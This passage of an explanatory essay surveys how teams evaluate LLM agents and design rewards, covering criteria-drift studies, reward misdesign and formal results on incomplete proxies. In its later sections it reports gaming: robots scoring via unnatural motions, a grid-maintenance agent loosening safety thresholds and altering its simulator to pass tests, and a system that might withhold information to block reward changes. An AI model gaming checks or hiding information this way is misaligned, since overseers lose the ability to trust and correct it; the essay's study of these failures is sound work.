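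The team can calculate how much its first reading was likely to miss. If a failure affects a share $p$ of all invoices, the chance that it appears at least once among $n$ randomly chosen ones is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

With 20 invoices, the team has an 88% chance of seeing a failure that affects one invoice in ten, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred. Reading 100 invoices would raise the second figure to 63%. At 10,000 invoices a month, the rarer failure produces about 100 wrong entries. The formula also holds only if the sample resembles the invoices the agent will meet later. If the company's test files contain no credit notes, the team will never see the agent mishandle one, however many files it reads.

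After release, the agent does get credit notes wrong. They reduce what the company owes, but the agent enters them as new bills. It also treats payment reminders as new invoices, so the company pays some suppliers twice. The team adds 25 tasks of these kinds to the suite. It also needs to revise one grader, whose query checks for exactly one new record, because a reminder should create none.

These failures appeared in production, but any bookkeeper could have told the team about reminders and credit notes before release. The team had asked its bookkeeper for the right answers to 100 invoices, but not what other kinds of documents arrive by post.

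### Rescoring after the suite changes

Version 1 passes 8 of the 25 new tasks. The team then builds version 2, which passes 91 of the original tasks and 19 of the new ones.

| | Original 100 tasks | 25 added tasks | All 125 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90 (90%) | 8 (32%) | 98 (78.4%) |
| Version 2 | 91 (91%) | 19 (76%) | 110 (88%) |

On the same 125 tasks, the agent's score rose from 78.4% to 88% after the update. The reported score fell from 90% to 88% because the 90% came from 100 tasks and the 88% from 125. A manager who looks only at the reported scores may conclude that the update made the agent worse.

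The size of the apparent drop depends on how many hard tasks the team added. If it had added 100 such tasks with the same pass rates, version 2 would have scored 83.5% and version 1 would have scored 61%. The reported score would have dropped by 6.5 points instead of 2, even though the agent would have been just as good. A team that judges itself by this score therefore has a reason to stop adding hard tasks.

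When a team changes its evaluation suite, it should rescore the old version of its agent on the new suite before comparing it with the new version. If only a grader has changed, the team can regrade its saved results. If the team has added tasks, it has to run the old version again, so it must keep that version working. This may be impossible if the old version used a model that another company has since withdrawn. The team can then compare the versions only on the original 100 tasks, where the score rose by just one point, from 90 to 91.

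Even the rescored figures don't estimate how often the agent is right in production. The team chose the 25 new tasks because version 1 had trouble with such documents, and then built version 2 to handle them. To estimate that, the team would need a fresh random sample of recent invoices. To track progress over longer periods, hamel.dev recommends also measuring the product itself, such as how many customers leave. The invoice team might count how many entries bookkeepers correct by hand.

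### A published process for planning and revising

*Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest academic account of this way of working. In its four-step process, the team first writes an evaluation plan based on the users' goals, the legal requirements and the agent's initial design. The team then turns the plan into test cases, runs them before release and during live use, and uses the results to improve the agent and update the tests. The plan comes first, as Anthropic would like, but Xia and colleagues expect it to change.

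They contrast this with test-driven development, in which programmers write a pass-or-fail test before each piece of code. They think that method assumes stable requirements and suits agents badly because several answers may be acceptable. The objection to pass-or-fail tests seems too strong, because Husain and Shankar recommend them for language models. They suggest replacing a 1-to-5 accuracy score with yes-or-no checks on whether each expected fact appears.

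Xia and colleagues also reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 from industry, most of them found in a June 2024 search. They classed 93% of the academic evaluations and 44% of the industry ones as taking place only before deployment. About 29% of the academic sources reported using the results to improve the system, compared with 81% of the industry ones. Researchers often have no deployed product to monitor, so the gap may reflect their circumstances more than which method works.

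The researchers tried out their process on an assistant for Australian tax professionals. The team could set the privacy and compliance requirements at the start because they were already in law. It began with ready-made metrics, then, after a first round of tests, worked with tax professionals and tax office representatives to write tax-specific test cases. Compliance questions often had a definite answer, but the right advice on strategy depended on how much risk the client would accept. The researchers' involvement ended before full deployment, so this trial doesn't test the part of the process that deals with live use.

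*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a process in which an agent must meet set thresholds before it enters service, including 0.90 for correctness and 0.70 for helpfulness. A new version must also beat the current version's score on the same evaluators. In a small trial, which the paper describes as a check of the design and not as statistical evidence, agents built on the model Nova Pro scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but 0.22 in longer conversations, so whether they met the helpfulness threshold depended on which test the team ran. The paper also lists one agent as having passed its first check with a correctness score of 0.80, below the stated minimum of 0.90. The effect of a threshold written in advance therefore still depends on which tests the team chooses and whether it enforces the threshold.

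### Experience without comparison groups

Most of this advice comes from people with something to sell. Ng's letters promote his course on agents. Husain and Shankar's page has a discount code for their own course, though it also warns that its contents are "sharp opinions" and "not universal truths". Anthropic sells models, and it says teams with evals can move to a new model in days instead of weeks. None of this makes the advice wrong, and these people have seen many more projects than most researchers. Husain alone says he has helped more than 30 companies. But consultants mostly meet teams that have asked for help, and none of them reports what happened to similar teams that worked in the other order.

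The rise from 33% to 95% at Nurture Boss, for instance, shows that the team fixed the problem it had chosen to work on, but not whether a team that wrote tests for dates before building the assistant would have fixed it sooner.

Surveys by researchers are less exposed to this conflict of interest, but they describe what teams do without showing what works. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, 70% relied on developers to test as a side task, and 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products. Many companies, then, have followed neither Anthropic's advice nor Husain and Shankar's. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build on existing models and found that the qualities they have to assess are often hard to define. This finding is consistent with the case for reading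 outputs first, but the study didn't test that approach.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the two orders of work. The closest is a study design in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026), which leaves the study itself to future work. Liang, who works at Oracle, wants teams to write acceptance tests before any prompts. In the proposed study, teams of the same size would build the same application with the same time budget and choice of models, but follow different workflows. The researchers would then score the results on realistic requests that no team had seen.

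The trial Liang proposes wouldn't settle Anthropic's dispute with Husain and Shankar, even if someone ran it. It would compare tests-first development with adjusting prompts after informal inspection and with building a system before running a fixed benchmark on it. Neither alternative is error analysis, so a fair trial would also need a group of teams that used error analysis.

Research on programming offers some indirect evidence. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) studied language models that write code and then write tests for it. Mistakes in the code often carried over into the tests, which made the tests much worse at catching them. Prompting the model to reason step by step appeared to make no difference. These results favour writing tests first, or at least independently of the code. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey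 of 87 research and supporting records, is more cautious, concluding that the evidence depends on how each system is set up and that giving a model tests doesn't ensure that it follows them.

Someone who reads an agent's outputs before writing its graders could make a similar mistake by coming to accept whatever the agent usually does. The invoice team can still read some outputs before deciding which fields to check, but to guard against this mistake, the bookkeeper should type in the correct values from the invoices without seeing the agent's answers.

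## Studies of people writing criteria and reward functions

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The practitioners' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers named "criteria drift". The study supports Shankar's advice that teams read outputs before writing evaluators.

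### The EvalGen study

The participants had answered a post on Twitter, and all of them had built products with language models. Their task was to check GPT-3.5-Turbo's output on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had listed up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, and described each in a sentence. It had been instructed not to extract hashtags as entities. Three participants changed the instructions, and one of them switched to a different task.

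Each participant had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool the researchers built. GPT-4 reads the instructions and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for a model grader, while the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the user's marks and shows the level of agreement in a report card.

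All nine participants first looked over the table of outputs. Six then asked for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions, and two graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria. Participants typically deleted some suggestions, added one or two criteria of their own, and graded more outputs.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Several changed earlier grades. One participant who had started by choosing criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Participants' ratings of whether the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. The researchers thought the low scores came mainly from participants being unsure of their own criteria.

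### Stating a criterion and changing it

Grading sometimes helped people say what they already wanted. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, for example, but they meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to list Nike at all, while another accepted "Nike" without the # sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which looked for the # character and suited only the second. The first participant refined the rule only after grading several outputs. But a colleague could have asked "What about #Nike?" before the model processed any tweets.

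In other cases, the criterion itself seemed to depend on the model's outputs. Two participants began with the rule that every entity must be a proper noun. After seeing that the outputs contained varying numbers of proper nouns, both wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. Neither would have had a reason to change the rule if GPT-3.5-Turbo had returned only proper nouns. Perhaps the outputs helped them notice that the rule was stricter than they needed, or perhaps they got used to the model's mistakes and lowered their standards. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but a team should want to know which is right, because a metric adjusted to fit whatever the current model does is a poor measure of the model's quality.

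### Can people finish their criteria first?

Shankar and colleagues infer that nobody can "completely determine" the criteria until people have judged some of the model's outputs. Nine people are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and the study's design doesn't really test it. Everyone looked over the outputs before starting, so nobody tried to write a full set of criteria without them. Participants also had little time to think and faced no consequences for a bad check. Even if the nine had been a random sample of practitioners, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

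The word "completely" also makes the claim easy to satisfy. If one criterion in a list of ten was added late, the original list was incomplete, even though it already had the other nine. The study contains some evidence that people can identify many of their criteria without seeing outputs. GPT-4 based its suggested criteria on the instructions, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions reflected what they wanted.

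The researchers doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for an hour or two, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs would keep coming. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by counting how many new criteria people add for every 20 outputs they read. The advice on hamel.dev to keep reading until new kinds of failure stop appearing works only if this number falls.

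### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, included the step that the EvalGen study lacked. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, five people who had received dietary advice and five who had been helped with maths by a tutor or teaching assistant. Each participant worked through three prompts, such as a request for dietary advice from a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease. For each prompt, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading three answers from different language models and adding to or refining their criteria. Five language models went through the same two steps.

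The paper reports the average number of criteria on each theme. Added up across themes, the averages are as follows.

| | Written before seeing outputs | Added or refined afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| People who had received dietary advice | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Language models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Maths teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| People who had had help with maths | 13.4 | 14.4 |
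| Language models, maths | 25.8 | 17.6 |

So roughly half of the criteria reached their final form after people had seen outputs. The experts added and refined the most relative to where they started. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote detailed rules from professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar, but nothing about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they averaged 4.2 criteria on that. The dietitians and teachers had no criteria on visual formatting at first but wrote some later, while the lay participants had asked for clear formatting from the start.

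Some of the later criteria filled gaps in earlier ones. One dietitian had written that an answer should not include specific diets such as ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting. When an answer recommended other diets she considered unsuitable, she added paleo and carb cycling to the list. Her view of such diets probably hadn't changed, but her first wording hadn't covered them all.

Other criteria seem to have come straight from the answers. After reading an answer that opened with a verdict on whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should give the verdict right away. Experts, lay participants and language models all began to ask for features they had just seen, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone, which made their criteria more alike. The language models did this most and, unlike the people, wrote no new criteria about what was missing or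 wrong. The paper warns that criteria drawn from an answer may endorse its errors.

In the table, the dietitians' average for follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the second figure counts only criteria that they added or changed. A dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no need to ask again, so the drop doesn't mean that the dietitians stopped caring about them. The study also had no group that spent the second 15 minutes thinking without seeing any outputs, and such a group might have come up with some of the same additions.

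Szymanski and colleagues confirm criteria drift but give nearly the opposite advice from Husain and Shankar. They want experts to write criteria before seeing any output, so that professional standards come first, and then to review outputs slowly for errors if the budget allows. Lay users would contribute during usability tests, when they see the outputs anyway. The researchers haven't tested whether criteria written this way improve grading. The outputs in their study date from August 2024, and answers from today's models might prompt people to add different criteria.

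*MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had similar results. It gave six people, mostly software engineers, 20 minutes to write criteria for a hospital intake chatbot, along with 50 of its exchanges with patients. They started from their own expectations and revised them as they read. They could usually pick out a bad reply but struggled to explain what was wrong with it. They also disagreed. One wanted the chatbot to skip phrases like "I am sorry you are not feeling well", while two others counted such small talk as empathy. Two of the study's researchers also worked on the study of dietitians and teachers, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

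The 35 people in the three studies read outputs that the researchers had produced in private. Nobody released a product, so the studies provide no evidence that a team has to wait for real users.

### Learning, inconsistency or order

People may change their criteria because they have learned something. But graders are also inconsistent, and would mark some outputs differently on another day for no particular reason. The order of the outputs may also matter, since a mediocre answer looks better after three terrible ones.

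To measure inconsistency, researchers could have people grade 20 outputs, then 80 others, and then the first 20 again without seeing their old grades. A second group would take a break instead of grading the 80. Suppose people in the first group change an average of six of their 20 grades. If people in the second group change five, most of the apparent drift is noise. If they change only one, grading the other 80 caused most of the first group's changes.

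Researchers could also easily test the effect of order by showing all graders the same 100 outputs, with half of the graders seeing the worst ones first. If the two halves end up with different criteria, the order must have contributed. Szymanski and colleagues varied the order of their prompts and outputs, but to balance out any effect rather than to measure it. One EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, which suggests that early outputs can have a lasting influence. In that case, the influence would have hidden drift, because the participant's opinion had changed without changing the grade.

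Learning is the hardest to establish, because it requires a standard independent of the grader. For the dietary advice, researchers could check whether the revised criteria pick out answers that a separate panel of dietitians considers harmful better than the original criteria do. Agreement between graders isn't enough, because people who see the same evidence tend to shift their beliefs in the same direction, according to research cited by Szymanski and colleagues. Their participants could therefore have converged on bullet points without learning what good advice looks like.

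Researchers could also give one group a weak model's outputs and another group a strong model's, then swap them. If the people who relaxed the proper-noun rule went back to the strict version after seeing better outputs, their criterion depended on the model they were grading. None of these experiments would be expensive, and researchers would learn more about criteria drift from them than from another study in which people only grade and revise.

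### Rewards fitted to one learner

People who design reward functions have long revised them by watching outputs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. In this process, designers train an agent, look at what it does, adjust the reward and train again. One motive is speed, since an agent rewarded only for success may learn slowly. Designers therefore add shaping rewards.

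Booth and colleagues studied the habit in a grid game that lasts 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes hungry again as soon as it stops eating, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward function is easy to write before any training. It gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is.

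The researchers first trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed the learning algorithm's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. A reward function's rank depended heavily on this setting. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. One reward function kept agents fed for an average of between 2 and 10 steps per game with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 43 and 51 with 0.8. When the researchers compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. They call a reward overfit when it does well with the algorithm and settings that the designer tried but badly across the wider range.

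They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this game. Participants tried four reward functions on average. All but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward. (People seem to like doing this. In a user study reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants who tuned rewards for a simulated lunar lander also chose frequent rewards over sparse ones.)

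Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the best strategy under their reward was not the best way to stay fed. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. One participant tried a reward that kept an agent trained with a standard algorithm fed for about 28 steps per game during training, then submitted another that kept the agent fed for only 0.2 steps.

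The 68% figure probably overstates overfitting. The researchers counted someone as having overfit if any earlier reward beat the final one with any of three standard algorithms, by a margin that works out to four steps per game. Because this test compares several earlier rewards under three algorithms, a person who picked a final reward at random would often meet the definition too.

The 53% doesn't depend on that definition, but trial and error may not have caused it. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best strategy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Although the numbers seem reasonable as a ranking of situations, rewards add up, and an agent that stays at the water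 collects 0.3 again and again without the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food. Someone who wrote the numbers once, without ever watching an agent, could have made the same mistake. Half of the participants changed their reward at some point after noticing what they thought was an error, so watching may have helped as well as harmed. The study had no comparison group that designed rewards without watching.

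In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) found that people produced better rewards, and took less time, when they designed a separate reward for each environment and an algorithm combined them than when they had to find a single reward that worked in every environment.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published research has the same problems as the grid game. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. Eight of these teams described how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. (Knox and two of his co-authors also worked on the grid study.)

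One of their tests compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions with enough detail for the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score.

A hypothetical reward shows how this happens. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 40 for a crash. Staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway earns 50 − 40 = 10, so the crash wins. If the designer raises the penalty to 150, the crash earns −100 and the reward passes the test. But it may still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues look for the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

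$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a trip. With 0, 100 and −100, $p$ is one half, so a car that crashes on every second trip, or once every 15 kilometres, scores as well as a parked one. A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres would need a penalty of about 10 million points. The two published rewards that scored the parked car higher failed this second test. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score as well as a parked one. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should hold to real-world standards.

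These calculations need no trained agent, so the designers could have done them before seeing any output. Watching the agent evidently didn't reveal the problem. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the papers, and suggest that trial and error had removed them. This is plausible because a designer sees what the agent has learned so far. But a reward that would favour crashing over staying parked looks fine while the agent is still learning to steer, and designers probably train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched.

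A large penalty can keep an agent from improving. An agent that drives badly may learn to stay parked, because that is the best choice at its skill level, and then it never learns to drive better. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the true penalty at the start, training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the agent improves.

They accept trial and error when designers are tuning shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward, or when an agent's behaviour has changed the designers' understanding of what they want. The second case allows for criteria drift, at least when the drift comes from learning. The people using EvalGen were still working out what they wanted from the tweets. In the grid game, everyone already knew that the agent should stay fed, so they could watch it to see how well it was learning, but they would learn nothing new about the goal. Booth and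 colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn.

### Automated trial and error

Language models can now do the adjusting by writing a reward function as code, training an agent on it, reading the results and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods on simulated robots. The paper says that rewards designed this way typically far surpass human-written ones. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of its authors watched videos of the robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally.

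On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the researchers, acting as raters, judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not only the training. The ratings are a small check because only two people made them. The raters agreed fairly closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether its behaviour was natural (0.54), so a designer who revises a reward to make behaviour look natural may be following one person's taste.

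Reviewers who watch videos of a robot can also miss serious faults. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video, so a reviewer would also need the force readings.

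## Formal results on incomplete objectives

The itch-scratching robot's designers could have added a penalty for pressing too hard once somebody had looked at the force readings, but they might then have kept finding other omissions. Several researchers have worked out mathematically what happens when a reward always leaves something out, and when it helps to revise the reward while the system runs.

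### Why rewards have gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each party must do and will receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as the pea contract. They compare a condition that no court can verify to a goal that nobody yet knows how to turn into a workable reward.

People also leave some gaps in contracts on purpose, planning to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the counterpart in reward design "planned iteration on rewards". A developer who plans to iterate has judged that a later reward, written with better information, will make up for the harm an imperfect one does in the meantime. This is reasonable for a film recommender, where a month of poor suggestions does little harm, but it would be reckless for a system that sets insulin doses.

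Some gaps in contracts are strategic. A seller who knows that the roof leaks may prefer a contract that doesn't mention roofs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this applies less directly to reward design, because designers don't bargain with machines over rewards. But they add that if a system predicted a change to its reward, it might withhold information to prevent the change.

This explains why gaps are common, but not how much harm they do. People do business under incomplete contracts every day, and courts and customs usually supply the missing terms, but no court does this for a reward function while a system is training.

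### What an omission costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the utility a person loses when an objective is incomplete. The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with $h(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $h$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

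The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$. The robot then changes the world gradually, using any method that keeps to possible states and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest value, because otherwise the robot could still lower that attribute and use the freed resources for one the proxy includes. This may do little harm if the lowest value is tolerable.

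The paper's main theorem describes when the harm has no limit. For any utility level $u$, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility down to $u$ or below if two conditions hold. One is that the set of possible states that are at least as good as $u$,

$$\{\, s : h(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\},$$

is closed and bounded for every $u$. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The other condition is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't closed and bounded for some $u$, then at least one incomplete proxy escapes this result.

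The first condition is plausible because trade-offs tend to get worse the further one goal is pursued. A website's first advertisements bring in money and annoy few people, but the fiftieth advertisement on a page earns little and drives readers away. The theorem holds for any optimisation method, but it describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't imply that a system trained briefly on an incomplete proxy will do harm.

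### A recommender in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$), and utility is $A + B + C + D$. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only $A + B$.

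The paper gives no starting values, so suppose that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), that no attribute can fall below zero, and that $A$ and $B$ rise together while $C$ and $D$ fall together.

| $A$ and $B$ (each) | $C$ and $D$ (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

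Utility rises with the proxy at first and reaches 20, the highest value the constraint allows, by the third row. It then falls while the proxy keeps rising, and the final 1% gain in the proxy lowers utility by almost two points. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in language models.

The floor of zero keeps the final loss to about 1.9 points compared with the start. At a second hypothetical site, the loss can grow without limit because well-being has no floor. Utility there is the sum of revenue $R$ and well-being $W$, and resources limit them to $2^R + 2^W \le 64$. The best state is $R = W = 5$, with a utility of 10. A robot rewarded only for revenue can approach but not reach $R = 6$. At $R = 5.9$, well-being is 2.1 and utility is 8.0. At $R = 5.99$, well-being is −1.2 and utility is 4.8. At $R = 5.999$, well-being is −4.5 and utility is 1.5. Each of these last two steps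 adds less revenue than the one before but lowers well-being by about another 3.3 points.

### When to change the proxy

To decide what the proxy should contain at a given moment, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use what they call the sensitivity of each attribute. This is how much utility the person gains for each unit of resources spent on it. In the recommender example it is

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial h / \partial s_i} = \frac{1}{2 s_i}$$

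At the start, $A$ and $B$ each have a sensitivity of 0.5, and $C$ and $D$ each have a sensitivity of 0.07, so resources do seven times as much good when the robot moves them to revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and moving resources no longer helps. If the robot continues until $A$ and $B$ are 6, their sensitivity drops to 0.08 while that of $C$ and $D$ rises to 0.13. The designers should then reward $C + D$ instead, or should have stopped the robot at 20.

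Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the proxy contains the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small enough rise in the proxy also raises true utility. The designers can then recalculate the sensitivities, choose a new proxy and continue until the top $J + 1$ sensitivities are equal.

The proof holds only if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers a missing attribute only when it uses the freed resources to raise the proxy. A wasteful robot might wipe out most of the site's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. If the designers can't rule this out, the only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch the robot off immediately, which also yields no gain.

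The robot must also be slow compared with the designers. If they check on the recommender when $A$ and $B$ have reached 6, they have lost half a point from the peak, and by 7 the entire gain has disappeared.

Finally, the designers have to know which attributes matter most at the moment. This is hard because they left well-being out of the proxy when they couldn't easily measure it. For the same reason, they may not notice when it falls from 7 to 5, and they would struggle to reward it afterwards.

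The person in the model knows the utility function from the beginning, so designers with the same knowledge could have written "reward $A + B$ until $A$ reaches 5, then stop" before switching the robot on. The results therefore support updating the reward when it can include only a few attributes at a time, but they don't show that designers have to see outputs to find out what they want.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider forbidding the robot to change anything that the proxy omits. With $A + B$ as the proxy and $C$ and $D$ fixed at 7, the recommender can't improve, because $A$ and $B$ already use up the remaining resources. The designers could instead reward $A + C$ while $B$ and $D$ stay fixed, which leads to (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Rewarding $B + D$ next leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the most and least sensitive attributes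 in this way reaches the best possible state. They concede that protecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes would be difficult in practice.

### Complete lists with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that listing every attribute in a proxy isn't enough, because the proxy can still get the trade-offs between them wrong. The paper takes up an objection by Neth, who pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that omit attributes altogether.

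Suppose the recommender's designers reward $10A + B + C + D$. The best state under this proxy has $A$ at about 9.9 and the other three at about 1, for a true utility of 12.8. The designers would have done better to leave out diversity and well-being, which gave 14.1.

Cross and colleagues assume that the range of possible states is bounded and consider the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that some proxy that values every attribute leads to whichever of these states people like least. For the recommender, one such least-liked state is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. A team that adds a missing criterion after release may therefore still have a bad metric if it gives the criterion too little weight.

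Checking a proxy against human judgements in most situations doesn't remove the danger either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls two railway switches, so the track has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy can match human judgements of the other three settings and still rate the crash highest. With ten switches, a proxy could be right about 1,023 of the 1,024 settings and still lead the agent to choose the worst one.

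Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and say they can't tell how likely training is to produce one. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the risk depends partly on how often a measure makes extreme errors. If the gap between the measure and the goal follows a bell curve, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are more common than that, the effect can be strong, because a system that searches for the highest score may mostly find large errors. It can be worse still if the size of the errors depends on how good the outcome is. So a team that wants to know before release whether its metric can withstand heavy optimisation needs to study the metric's worst errors, because average accuracy reveals little about them.

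### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed reward safe for a very capable system. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system achieved them.

One example from Marklund and colleagues is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

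Their main result is a lower bound on the number of bits of information about the designer's wishes that the reward must contain:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[ V \log_2 \frac{V}{v} + (1 - V)\log_2 \frac{1 - V}{1 - v} \right]$$

Here $V$ is the lowest average outcome the designer would accept, and $v$ is roughly what a system would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest single outcome if it tried. If $p$ is small, the designer has to describe many acceptable outcomes, because the system will be unable to bring about most of them.

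If $V$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the expression in brackets is about 2.3, and the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The prohibitive figure that Marklund and colleagues reach for their coding agent depends on their guesses that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the designer would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

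The proof also assumes that the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for any other. Under this assumption, a designer who explained that a blackout in one city is bad would have to explain it again for the next city. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which similar outcomes share a reward, and argue that the designer's task would probably still be too large. But people generalise well beyond similar outcomes, and models trained on human writing do too, to some extent.

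They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a small amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on the designer's starting point, provided the system doesn't optimise too hard, much as the recommender did well until it reached 20. They expect that continual updating would help too, because the designer could watch the system act and the system could ask about cases it was unsure of. But they leave open whether this would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

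### Evaluations that cover part of the work

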